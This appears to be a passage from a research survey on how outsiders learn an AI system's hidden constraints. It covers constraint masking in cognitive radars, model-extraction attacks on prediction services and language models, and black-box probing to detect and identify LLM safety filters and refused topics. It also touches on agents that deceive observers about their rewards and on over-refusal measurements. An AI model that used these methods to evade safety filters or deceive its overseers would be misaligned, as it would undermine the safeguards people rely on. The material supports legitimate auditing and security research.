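To hide its limit, the agent has to act as if its budgets were different from the real ones. In each test it makes the best choice for a false budget, and the scheme picks the false budgets that achieve the required margin with the smallest total squared difference from the real ones. The squared difference counts a budget that is too low the same as one that is too high, but the paper describes the false budgets throughout as violations of the real constraint.

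A small margin gives rather weak secrecy. As long as η is below 1, the true constraint can still be among the candidates, so an adversary who keeps the whole set hasn't ruled it out. The margin also depends only on the tightest inequality, so one pair of answers can make it small even if all the others fit the true constraint well.

### The radar experiments

A cognitive radar adapts its signal to whatever it is tracking. A hostile aircraft that learned the radar's goal or limits could jam it more effectively. In the simulation by Pattanayak and colleagues, the aircraft ran 100 tests, each with a different pattern of interference. The radar responded with a signal described by six numbers, chosen to stand out as clearly as possible from interference and noise within a limit on transmission cost. The researchers varied η, the degree of masking, from 0.05 to 0.95. More masking required a larger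 violation of the limit, but they describe the violation as small relative to the harm done to the adversary. However, they measured that harm by η itself, so the experiment doesn't show how far the adversary's estimate was from the true limit.

*Meta-Cognition* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) uses a more concrete measure, although its radar hides its goal rather than its constraint. The adversary sees noisy measurements of 20 responses and tests whether the radar is optimizing anything at all. The test is meant to wrongly reject a real optimizer at most 5% of the time. The radar balances its performance against the adversary's chance of error, and the weight given to that chance is adjustable.

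| Weight on confusing the adversary | Adversary's error rate | Radar's loss of utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.008 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.050 |

The loss doesn't rise steadily, perhaps because the search algorithm finds only a locally best solution. Confusing the adversary completely can require a much larger loss. Against a test that tolerates 20% errors, the radar drove the error rate to 100% with a loss of 0.4. Pattanayak and colleagues expect the approach to extend easily to constraints. They also find noisy measurements harder to exploit than exact ones, because small deviations are less likely to mislead an adversary who already allows for noise.

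The agent may also be uncertain, since it might have only a rough idea of the goals that the adversary has set. For this case, Pattanayak and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that masking fails to bring the margin down to its target:

P(failure) ≤ Φ(2LΔκ / s)ᴷ.

K is the number of tests, and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. L limits how steeply the goals can vary, Δ limits how much the slack differs between inequalities, κ limits a ratio of slopes, and s is the typical error in the agent's knowledge of the goals. With 100 tests, if the fraction in parentheses is 1, then Φ is about 0.84 and the bound is about 3 in 100 million. If the fraction is 3, the bound is 87%, which is a weak guarantee.

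More tests make failure less likely, even though queries normally help an adversary, because the margin depends on the worst-fitting pair of answers and more tests provide more pairs. The bound also improves as the agent's knowledge gets worse. With almost perfect knowledge, the fraction becomes huge and the bound approaches 1, but in that case the scheme should reach its target anyway, by construction.

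### When the constraint is a safety rule

A radar that briefly uses more power than planned has probably done little harm. The shop might also accept occasionally paying $105 to disguise a $100 limit. If the limit were a soft constraint, such as a daily average, the chatbot could even make up the extra $5 by paying out less later. But if the rule is that a chatbot must never help anyone make a weapon, hiding the rule by violating it means sometimes giving the adversary the prohibited answer.

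The agent can instead hide its constraint while obeying it, a version that Pattanayak and colleagues include in their longer radar paper. From the options within the agent's real budget, the scheme picks those that reduce the margin enough with the smallest loss of utility. They tried it over 50 tests on a radar that divides its beam among four targets and has a hidden limit on total intensity. The radar never exceeded the limit, and its loss of utility increased with η.

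The shop's chatbot could do the same. The first customer valued their $100 in cash at $20 more than the second customer's package, the smallest such gap in the competitor's data. Suppose the chatbot offers the first customer $10 in cash and $180 in credit instead. The shop still spends exactly $100, and the gap falls to $2, which corresponds to η = 0.9. But the new package is worth only $82 to the first customer, who had made it clear that they preferred cash.

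The radar's losses come from dealing with an opponent. A public chatbot can't detect which users are testing it, so it would have to give everyone altered answers, and ordinary customers would bear nearly all of the loss in quality.

With a yes-or-no limit, extra caution means refusing requests that the rule allows. If the written limit is $100 but the chatbot rejects every refund above $90, an outsider will infer a limit of $90 and never learn the written one. The outsider can still find the limit that the chatbot enforces, which is what matters to someone seeking the largest available refund. To blur that limit as well, the chatbot would have to vary its caution from case to case. Customers with similar claims would then get different answers, and some would reasonably complain.

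Either version would also be hard to use in a chatbot. The theory describes options by quantities such as signal power, with costs that rise as the quantities rise, and it's not clear what the equivalent would be for the content of a conversation. The radar also receives a whole batch of tests before it responds, so it can choose all its deviations together, whereas a chatbot has to answer each message before it sees the next.

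### If the adversary knows about the masking

These results assume an adversary who takes the agent's choices at face value. An adversary who knew about the scheme might look for the true constraint near the edge of the candidate set instead of the middle. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2021), the first paper in this line of work, raised this case as an open question, and the 2022 papers leave it to future work. The natural approach is to treat the interaction as a game in which each side anticipates the other. Pattanayak and colleagues explain that such a game might have no stable solution in which both sides play fixed strategies, or might have more than one.

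The agent also has to know which inference method the adversary uses, because that method's inequalities define the margin. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) avoids this requirement by steering the agent's behavior as far as possible from what is optimal for its true reward, whatever method the observer uses. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), the agent can lead an observer to a particular false conclusion, with a proven limit on how much reward it gives up. Both papers are about hiding rewards, so they don't show whether an agent that always obeys a safety rule could hide that rule without losing too much reward.

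The operator of a public chatbot would find it harder to keep a masking scheme secret than a military radar's designers would, because users compare answers online and would notice if similar requests got different treatment.

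## How many queries it takes to copy a model or map its boundary

In the radar simulation, the hostile aircraft ran 100 tests. Whether that is a lot depends on how much each response reveals and how many different limits the radar might have. The same two quantities determine how many queries it takes to study any hidden constraint. They help explain why researchers could copy some commercial classifiers exactly for a few cents, while even the developer of a large language model can't list everything the model will refuse.

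### Counting the answers

Suppose the shop's refund limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, and the chatbot approves every request up to the limit and refuses the rest. Each response is a yes or a no, so ten responses can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, just enough to give every limit its own pattern. Nine responses have only 512 patterns, so some limits would share a pattern and the outsider couldn't tell them apart. Ten responses are enough if each request splits the remaining candidates in half. Finding the limit to the nearest cent raises the number of candidates to about 100,000 but requires only 17 responses.

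Telling N possible rules apart generally takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no answers, because each answer carries at most one bit. Randomness in the answers raises this minimum. For example, if the chatbot gives the wrong answer 11% of the time, each answer carries at most half a bit, so the outsider needs at least about twice as many.

The minimum also depends on which rules the outsider considers. Suppose a refund claim is described by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is a receipt and whether the item was on sale. There are 1,024 combinations of facts, and an arbitrary rule could approve any selection of them, which makes 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Telling these apart takes 1,024 answers, one for every combination. If the rule is instead a list of requirements, where each fact must be true, must be false or doesn't matter, there are only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules and the minimum falls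 to 16 answers. This reduction comes entirely from the assumption about the rule's form, and 16 answers may not reveal whether that assumption is wrong.

### When a refusal reveals almost nothing

The number of queries needed can be far higher than the minimum. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) analyzed several kinds of questions a learner might ask about an unknown set. One kind, the membership query, asks whether a particular item belongs to the set. An outsider makes a membership query by sending a request and seeing whether the system allows it.

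Angluin's simplest hard case is a set that contains a single string of n binary digits. There are 2ⁿ candidates, so the counting argument gives a minimum of n answers. In the worst case, though, every method needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries, because each "no" eliminates only one string. With 20 digits, that is 1,048,575 queries instead of 20. The first answer is almost certain to be "no", so it carries only about 0.00002 bits on average.

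Refund rules can have the same problem. If the chatbot approves a claim only when all ten facts have one particular combination of values, an outsider may need 1,023 requests to find it. If the rule is a list of requirements, one approved claim leaves open only which of the ten facts matter, and ten more answers can settle that. Users of public chatbots have plenty of approved requests to start from, since most requests are allowed. Constraints that cover a single obscure topic are hard to find, because nearly every query gets the expected answer and rules out almost nothing.

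Angluin also studied equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and receives either a confirmation or a counterexample. If the learner may propose any rule at all, about log₂ N equivalence queries always suffice. For the single hidden string, one query is enough, because the learner can propose that the set is empty and receive the string as the counterexample. Chatbots don't answer equivalence queries, but a user who posts a screenshot of a bizarre refusal can accidentally give everyone else a counterexample they might never have found.

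A learner without equivalence queries can test a proposed rule on random examples. A rule that agrees with enough of them is probably approximately right. For the hidden string, the number of random examples needed grows only in proportion to n, while an exact answer takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries. But the learner can succeed by this standard with the wrong string, because the guessed and true rules differ only on cases that rarely come up. An approximate copy of a constraint can likewise be wrong in rare cases and still count as a success.

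These examples show that the number of queries depends on the structure of the whole family of rules as well as the number of candidates. Theorists have proposed many ways to measure this structure. A later overview, *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001), covers eight of them, including the teaching dimension and the fingerprint dimension.

### Choosing the questions and getting numbers back

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the learner picks which examples to have labeled. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) argue that copying a model through its query interface is almost the same problem, so results about active learning also apply to it. To find a single threshold with an error of ε, a learner needs roughly 1/ε examples if they are drawn at random, but about log₂(1/ε) if it chooses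 them. For an error of 0.1%, that is about 1,000 examples against 10, which roughly indicates how much the shop's competitor gains by sending its own requests instead of reading old conversations.

An outsider can also invent inputs that would never come up in normal use. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that a person may find such inputs awkward to label, but an automated service will classify even nonsense. Using only the predicted labels, they copied most of the linear classifiers they tried with about 900 queries, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices.

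Many services return more than a label. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, examined commercial services that also returned a confidence score, and the scores turned out to be extremely revealing. A logistic model, one of the most common kinds of classifier, multiplies each of its d input features by a weight, adds up the results and a constant β, and converts the total into a probability:

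f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

Anyone who sees the score can reverse the last step, since w·x + β = ln(f(x) / (1 − f(x))). Each score therefore gives a linear equation in the d weights and β. So d + 1 scores, or 21 for a model with 20 features, are necessary and sufficient to determine the model, as long as none of the inputs is redundant given the others.

Yes-or-no answers require far more queries. The boundary of the same model has 20 free numbers, because doubling all the weights and β doesn't move it. Locating each number among about 1,000 values requires at least 20 × 10 = 200 answers. The table shows the gap in experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, giving the average number of queries and how often the copy then agreed with the original.

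| Type of model | Queries with scores | Agreement | Queries with labels only | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, two classes | 41 | 100% | 827 | over 99% |
| Logistic, several classes | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | 98–99% |

For the two-class models, an older method that locates the boundary more precisely needed about 2,050 labels, or 50 times as many queries as with scores. Amazon returned scores with 16 significant digits, so each score could carry up to 53 bits, compared with at most one bit for a yes-or-no label. The similarity between 50 and 53 is probably a coincidence, but the comparison helps show why a long decimal reveals so much more than a label.

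The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on live services, using models they had trained themselves. They copied a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon's service in a little over a minute for about $0.07, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tried.

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that these were small models with few features, and that a large neural network might take orders of magnitude more queries. They also thought a provider could easily spot the random inputs used in the experiments. The first objection is more serious for chatbots, because a language model has billions of weights and takes text rather than a short list of features. Tramèr and colleagues mostly knew what kind of model they were copying and what its features were. They didn't test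 services that turn text into features, though they expected such conversions to be easy to work out.

### What counts as a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several standards for a copy. Task accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is how often it agrees with the original on a chosen set of inputs. Functional equivalence requires it to give the same answer as the original on every possible input.

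A copy that approves the gift-card claims the shop's chatbot wrongly rejects has higher task accuracy but lower fidelity. It would suit a competitor who wants a good product, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know how the shop treats its customers.

Functionally equivalent networks can have different weights. In the most common type of network, doubling everything that goes into a neuron and halving everything that comes out leaves the network's behavior unchanged. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change it either. Queries can therefore at most narrow a network down to a family of networks that behave alike.

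Copying a model exactly takes far more queries per parameter than imitating it approximately. Jagielski and colleagues used about 140,000 queries to train an imitation of an image classifier with 193 million parameters, which its owner had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The imitation wasn't exact, but it recognized images better than the same network trained without the original's outputs. With about 150,000 queries, they recovered a network with 12,500 parameters so exactly that the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. The exact method took about 12 queries per parameter, worked only for networks with one hidden layer, and required raw scores at full numerical precision. If it worked on a model with 100 billion parameters, it would take 1.2 trillion queries at the same rate.

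A copy of a model is least reliable on unusual inputs. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the same labeled pictures of clothing, changing only the random choices made in training. The copies agreed with each other and the original about 93.4% of the time on ordinary test pictures, 67% on pictures altered to cause mistakes, and 60% on random noise. Using the original's own random settings raised the first figure only to 93.7%. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the highest fidelity reached in a study that gave the adversary all the training data and settings. Jagielski and colleagues got 97.6% on photographs of house numbers with 4,000 queries, so 93.4% isn't a universal limit. The lower agreement on unusual pictures is a problem for an outsider who studies constraints, because prohibited requests and requests near the boundary are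 usually rare in the data.

Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks take on the order of pᵏ queries to copy exactly, where p is the number of values each input can have. These networks have two layers, each 3k neurons wide. With p = 256, as in an ordinary digital image, and k = 10, copying one takes about 10²⁴ queries, even if every query returns full scores. Such a network gives the same output everywhere except in one tiny region, which makes it a neural version of Angluin's hidden string. Someone who obtained an exact copy might not be able to confirm that it was exact, because deciding whether two networks always agree is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights. This means that no known method is fast in every case.

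### Mapping a region and finding its best point

When a constraint limits several quantities at once, the allowed combinations form a region. The shop's limit on cash plus half the store credit involved two quantities, and the region had a straight edge. Mathematicians know most about convex regions, where the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the region. Because convexity is a strong assumption, one might hope it makes a region easy to map.

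It doesn't, if there are many dimensions. Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, prove that learning a convex region in d dimensions to within an error of ε can take

2^Ω(√(d/ε))

queries, where Ω means "at least a constant times". For a fixed error, making d four times as large doubles the exponent, which squares the bound. The result holds even if the learner can also draw random points from inside the region.

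The proof starts from a solid with 2ⁿ flat faces in n dimensions. Adding a low pyramid to any selection of the faces keeps the solid convex. A query about one pyramid gives no information about the others. With n = 20 there are over a million faces, so a few thousand queries leave nearly all of them unchecked. Goyal and Rademacher then combine many such solids to make the differences between regions large enough to matter.

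An outsider with a narrower aim needs far fewer queries. Vempala (2026), in *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies*, considers someone who has one allowed point and wants to know how far the region extends in a particular direction. For a shop customer, this could be the most valuable package the chatbot would approve. An earlier algorithm does this with roughly n² membership queries in n dimensions, and Vempala proves that no method can do substantially better, even to get within a factor of two. Four times as many dimensions therefore means about 16 times as many queries, which is still far less than squaring the number of queries. An outsider can thus find the best available deal without knowing most of the rule. Tramèr and colleagues note that evading a classifier also seems easier than copying it.

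Sometimes the outsider only wants to sort a fixed list of cases into allowed and forbidden. *Active Learning a Convex Body in Low Dimensions* (2019) studies this problem with an unusually helpful source of answers, which also supplies, for each forbidden point, a flat surface separating that point from the entire allowed region. This is a bit like a refusal that comes with a true and general reason. In easy instances, a handful of queries sorts the whole list, but in the worst case the learner still has to ask about every point. This happens when no point lies in between the others, because any subset of them could then be the allowed ones.

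These theorems apply only loosely to chatbots, because there is no obvious message halfway between two others and no reason to expect the allowed messages to form a convex region in the numbers a model uses internally. The theorems mainly make it implausible that a general method could map an arbitrary constraint on many quantities with few queries, since in the worst case no method can do so even when the constraint is convex.

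### Recovering a network from its labels

The exact method of Jagielski and colleagues relied on scores. For some years, it was unclear whether anyone could recover a deep network's weights from only the labels it assigns. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) showed that this is possible, with effort that grows as a power of the network's size rather than exponentially. "Hard-label" means that the system returns only its top choice.

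This is compatible with the theorem about networks that take pᵏ queries even with scores because, as Jagielski and colleagues anticipated, any efficient method has to make assumptions that exclude such networks. The main question is whether those assumptions hold for networks that people actually use.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that the number of queries needed is not always polynomial. A neuron of the usual type is either active or inactive on a given input, and the outsider learns about its weights by seeing it switch. Some neurons are active on almost every input, and seeing one of these switch takes exponentially more queries as the network gets deeper. A single such neuron can stop the recovery, and ignoring it leaves a significant error. Ito and colleagues propose a way around the problem that draws on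 more than one layer.

The methods have also become faster. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) removes a computational bottleneck and reports a speedup of several orders of magnitude. Its experiments used simple fully connected networks and LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) continues the same line of work.

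Withholding scores therefore doesn't guarantee that a small network stays secret. Extending these attacks to a chatbot is much harder, because they treat the input as a list of numbers that the outsider can adjust in tiny steps, and they need the network to respond consistently. A chatbot's users can only change whole words or characters, and its answers are partly random.

### Watermark detectors

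Researchers who studied digital watermarks had already been working on the same problem. A digital watermark is a pattern that a publisher adds to an image, a recording or a film, usually to trace or prevent illegal copying. It is too faint for people to notice, but a detector designed for that pattern can find it. Detectors had to be widely available to be useful, for example inside media players that refused to play unauthorized copies, so anyone who owned one could use it to test whether any file was marked or unmarked.

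*Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) shows how closely attacks on machine learning match attacks on digital watermarking. A watermark detector is a classifier with two classes. Altering a marked image until the detector no longer finds the watermark is equivalent to evading a filter, and reconstructing the hidden pattern is equivalent to copying a model. The two research communities had developed similar attacks and defenses without noticing each other's work. Watermarking researchers had mostly studied the harder case, in which the attacker sees only yes-or-no answers, because a detector only has to report whether the watermark is present.

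The simplest watermarks have detectors with a flat boundary, and the number of boundary points needed to recover the pattern is proportional to the number of values in the image. A 128-by-128-pixel grayscale image has 16,384 values. If locating each point takes ten queries, the attack needs on the order of 160,000 queries, which an attacker can easily run if the detector is a program on their own computer.

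An attacker who alters one watermarked image removes the mark from that image alone, but one who recovers the watermark pattern can remove it from every image that carries it and add it to images the publisher never marked. Designers responded by making the boundary more complicated or less predictable and by watching for suspicious sequences of queries. Quiring and colleagues judge that many of these defenses stop only specific attacks, and that it is often unclear whether complicated boundaries give lasting protection.

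### What language models' interfaces gave away

In 2024, two groups showed that the interfaces of commercial language models revealed facts about how the models were built. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is its hidden dimension. The final layer turns this list into perhaps 100,000 scores, one for each possible next word or word fragment. Because all those scores come from a few thousand numbers, they can't all vary independently, and the amount of independent variation reveals the hidden dimension.

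In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, whose hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048, for less than $20. They also determined the hidden dimension of the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish the figure, and they estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently put GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096.

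OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, which made the attack harder. OpenAI, for example, restricted how users could combine log-probabilities with another setting.

This revealed little about hidden constraints. The hidden dimension is a clue to a model's size, and the final layer is only the last of many steps, but neither shows what the model refuses. A side finding by Finlayson and colleagues may be more useful to an auditor. They found that the pattern in the scores changes when the provider updates the model, which could help an auditor check whether refusals from two different weeks came from the same model.

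Zhao and colleagues conclude in their survey that recovering all of a model's parameters remains impractical when it has billions. They worry more about partial recovery, and about models that run on phones and other devices an attacker can physically examine.

### Copying abilities on a large scale

Outsiders can imitate a language model's abilities without access to its weights. Developers have long trained small models on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation, and it also works through a public interface. Zhao and colleagues trace such copying from early imitations of services built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to imitations of today's chatbots. Early attempts took millions of queries, and later ones took fewer because they used more informative prompts. Some copies outperformed the originals on the relevant tests.

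Copying can be this efficient even though, by the counting argument, a few million answers can't determine billions of parameters. Copiers usually start with a capable model of their own, so the answers only have to supply what it lacks. A chatbot's answer is also hundreds of words long and carries far more than a single bit. And copiers aim for task accuracy, the least demanding of the standards that Jagielski and colleagues describe.

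In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy its Claude models. That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. The same month, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse and have an interest in stricter rules for Chinese companies, and outsiders can't check the account records. It is also hard to tell from the figures how much the exchanges contributed to any finished model.

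### Whether the constraints come along

Anthropic warns that models built by copying another model's abilities probably won't retain the original's safeguards. This is a prediction about what copiers will do, not a measurement of how copies behave, but it is plausible. A copy learns from the answers in its training data, and a developer who wants a model that writes good software will mostly collect answers about software. If none of the prompts approach a limit, the data contain no trace of it. Even if some do, the copier can choose whether to keep the refusals.

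Some evidence suggests that copies pick up traits their makers didn't intend, though it isn't about refusals. Zhao and colleagues report that some replicated models respond and identify themselves in ways strikingly similar to the original provider's models. They also describe an experiment by He and colleagues in which the copy had similar weaknesses to the original when given deliberately misleading inputs. In the earlier example, a competitor who trains on the shop's conversations without sorting them would get a chatbot that turns down large refunds.

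It can be hard to learn about the original's constraints from a copy. When the copy refuses something, the refusal could come from the original's answers, from the model that the copier started with, or from how the copy generalized to a case that the data didn't cover. The experiment with pictures of clothing suggests that this generalization varies from one training run to the next. The original's refusals may also have come from its training, its system prompt or a filter, but the copy learns them all in its own weights, which don't show where each one came from.

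Someone who queries a model through the developer's paid interface usually supplies their own system prompt, so the answers contain no information about the prompt a particular shop has written for its chatbot. A competitor who wants to copy the shop's rules has to question the shop's chatbot.

Queries to a copy are free, unlimited and invisible to the original's operator. They can suggest where a limit might be, but checking each suggestion takes more queries to the original. A safety filter that runs as a separate component is likely to be easier to copy or map. It is often far smaller than the chatbot it protects, and because it only allows or blocks, every response gives information about the constraint.

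## What queries reveal about the safety filters and refusals of language models

Since 2025, several research groups have measured how much outsiders can learn about a language model's limits by querying it. Some only tried to detect a safety filter, while others tried to identify the filter, list the topics a model refuses to discuss, or train a copy. They mostly report high success rates, but it isn't always clear what these measure, because a chatbot's refusals can come from a filter or from the model behind it.

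### Refusals with different causes

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 appeared to refuse 23.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). The provider's filter had blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model had written a refusal to only 6.2%. Almost three quarters of the apparent refusals came from the filter, so retraining the model to be less cautious would not have removed them.

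Even the refusals that a model writes are hard to count. In a large pool of prompts, a search for stock phrases counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, but a judge that assessed what the replies did counted 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the search counted 7.0% and the judge counted 11.5%, because the model declines in a more conversational style. GPT-5 mini looked nearly five times as likely to refuse as Opus 5 according to the search, but less than twice as likely according to the judge.

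A filter can also hide how cautious the model is. In one setting that Zhang and colleagues compared, the filter blocked 28 attacks and the model refused 34 of those that got through. In their artificial 99% setting, the filter blocked 98 and the model refused about one, because almost none reached it. An outsider would have seen only that total refusals rose from 62 to 99.

### Whether there is a filter

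Hackett and Garraghan tested whether outsiders can detect a filter by building 162 systems that combined nine filters, six ways of presenting a block to the user, and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Their method had only black-box access and no advance information about the system. With 40 queries per system, it detected the filter in all 162 and raised no false alarms on the unfiltered control systems. For comparison, a language model that judged from the replies detected filters with 86% accuracy but reported one in 33% of the controls.

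Forty queries is very few, but the counting argument gives no reason to expect that detecting a filter would take many, because whether one exists is a single yes-or-no fact. The method also identified the broad kinds of content each filter covers, such as toxic language or attempts to override the operator's instructions. These results mostly agreed with the vendors' descriptions. One filter sold to detect one kind of attack also seemed to react weakly to another. That could be an error in the method or a gap in the vendor's description, though the two kinds of attack also overlap.

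Hackett and Garraghan then tested whether the method could attribute individual refusals to the filter or the model, using 100 prompts it had not seen before. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision, P, is the share of the refusals attributed to the filter that really came from it. Recall, R, is the share of the filter's blocks that the method found. The formula is

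F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both rates are high. If a filter caused 50 of 100 refusals, and a method attributed 50 to it and was right about 49, then P, R and F1 would all be 98%. Hackett and Garraghan report an average F1 of 98%. Five of the nine filters had perfect scores, so the other four averaged about 95% if each filter had equal weight.

An F1 score depends on how common the filter's blocks are. The method in the example misses 2% of the filter's blocks and wrongly attributes 2% of the model's refusals to the filter. If the filter caused only 20 of 1,000 refusals, the method would correctly attribute about 20 refusals to the filter and wrongly attribute about 20 others to it. Precision would fall to about 50% and F1 to about 66%. When a product's filter is rarely used, each attribution to the filter is therefore much less reliable than the headline figure suggests.

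The experiment's main strength is that the researchers built the systems themselves, so they knew the correct answers. But the 162 systems shared nine filters, so they were not 162 independent tests, and the controls covered only three models. A commercial product might also have several filters, its own system prompt and other software around the model, any of which could make it harder to tell what caused a refusal. The results show that outsiders can often tell a filter's block from a model's refusal, but not how often this would work on products that someone else built.

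### Which filter it is

Many operators use open filters, which anyone can download. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, mention that Meta's Llama Guard 3 had about 336,000 downloads in March 2025. They tested whether an outsider could recognize such a filter inside a chatbot, with WildGuard and three generations of Llama Guard as the candidates. For each of two language models, they built 11 chatbots, one without a filter and ten with different filters.

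The method requires a copy of the candidate filter as well as black-box access to the chatbot. It compares how often the two reject a set of test inputs and gives a score between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as a match. It gave the right answer for every chatbot, whether the filter checked inputs or outputs. In a further test, it was also right about all 36 combinations of filters, most of which used one filter for inputs and another for outputs.

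The match scores are more informative than the perfect accuracy. In the test of input filters, the chatbot that used WildGuard scored 1.00 as a match for it, and no other chatbot scored above 0.05. Related filters were harder to tell apart. In the test of output filters, a chatbot with Llama Guard 3 scored 0.44 as a match for Llama Guard 2, not far below the cutoff. Two filters called Aegis, which are retrained versions of the original Llama Guard, scored 1.00 and 0.81 as matches for it. Yang and colleagues count these as successes because they were looking for a filter or anything derived from it. A match therefore identifies a family of filters. If an operator retrained Llama Guard on its own rules, the resulting filter might also match, even if the retraining had changed the decisions an outsider cares about.

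The experiment separated the filter's effects from the model's fairly well. The choice of language model made almost no difference to the results when the filter checked inputs, and only a slight difference when it checked outputs. But Yang and colleagues tested only open filters that are language models, not word lists or commercial moderation services, and they describe identifying a fully proprietary filter as a harder problem. If a company had written its own filter, the method could at most rule out the candidate filters.

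A correct match would let an outsider download the filter and examine it in private, without querying the chatbot again or needing a surrogate. The test could also help filter developers check whether a company is using their work without permission.

### Several filters in one product

*Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) studied DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, two commercial image generators from OpenAI, which had published little about how it filtered them. DALL·E 3 used a language model to rewrite each prompt before the image model received it, and its developer interface returned the rewritten text along with the image. The researchers could therefore examine the rewritten prompts as well as the images and refusals.

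Villa and colleagues first tested whether DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 had the same filters. Of 84 prompts, both accepted 47 and both rejected 18. DALL·E 3 rejected 11 that DALL·E 2 accepted, and DALL·E 2 rejected 8 that DALL·E 3 accepted. These 19 disagreements suggest that the filters differ, but they are weak evidence by themselves because DALL·E 3 sometimes rejected a prompt on one attempt and accepted it on another. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to randomness in the prompt rewriting.

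In a second test that avoided the problem, the researchers took 100 rewritten prompts for which DALL·E 3 had already produced images and gave them to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. If DALL·E 3 had applied DALL·E 2's filter to its rewritten text, it should have rejected those 23 as well, so DALL·E 3 didn't simply include the older filter.

Villa and colleagues also checked whether either product relied on the Moderation API, a filter that OpenAI offers to the public. The filter flagged 363 of their prompts, and DALL·E 3 rejected 344 of these but accepted 19. The researchers conclude that the public filter wasn't making the decisions. The 19 exceptions rule out the filter at its usual setting, but outsiders have no obvious way to rule out a more permissive version of it.

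One of the limits found in DALL·E 3 produces no refusals. When the system rewrote a harsh prompt, it tended to make the prompt milder. In one test, rewriting reduced a measure of toxicity by 64% on average among the 33 English prompts that the system accepted. A user who saw only the picture might assume that the image model had misunderstood the request.

Villa and colleagues infer from further measurements that DALL·E 2 first checked prompts against a list of forbidden words and then applied at least one other filter, and that DALL·E 3 had an early check on text and a late check on finished images. Some of this evidence came from internal details that ChatGPT's website sent to users' browsers but did not display. The researchers reported the leak to OpenAI, which acknowledged it. They are fairly confident about the order of the stages but only suggest how each one works. Because they could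 not inspect the systems directly, their diagram is a hypothesis, and other arrangements might also fit the observations.

### Which topics a model refuses

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to list the topics that are off limits to a model. They tested their method on Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers published the data used to train its refusals, which cover 36 topics. Within 1,000 prompts, the method found 31 of these topics according to the paper's abstract, but 30 according to its breakdown by category. The reported recall of 0.83 matches the count of 30.

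Simply asking the model to list its forbidden topics turned up 28 with fewer prompts, which makes the new method's result less impressive. Both approaches found all 16 topics in harm-related categories, such as privacy and misinformation, but most people could have guessed those. The six topics that the new method missed were mostly requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking it to share a dream. A list of this sort contains few unusual rules, which would be the hardest to guess and the most interesting to find.

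Recall also does not show how many topics a method listed by mistake, only how many of the known topics it found. Checking for mistakes would be difficult, because the published data cover only what the developers trained the model to refuse, and the model may have generalized to other subjects. The method counts a topic as refused if the model declines at least half of a small set of requests about it. A topic can therefore be listed even though the model answers many questions about it, and the list does not show which requests the model refuses. For example, "weapons" might be listed for a model that discusses medieval swords.

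The method requires researchers to write the opening words of the model's answer, which most products don't allow. Anthropic's developer interface allowed this at the time, but the interfaces for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not. The shop's customers would not be able to do it either.

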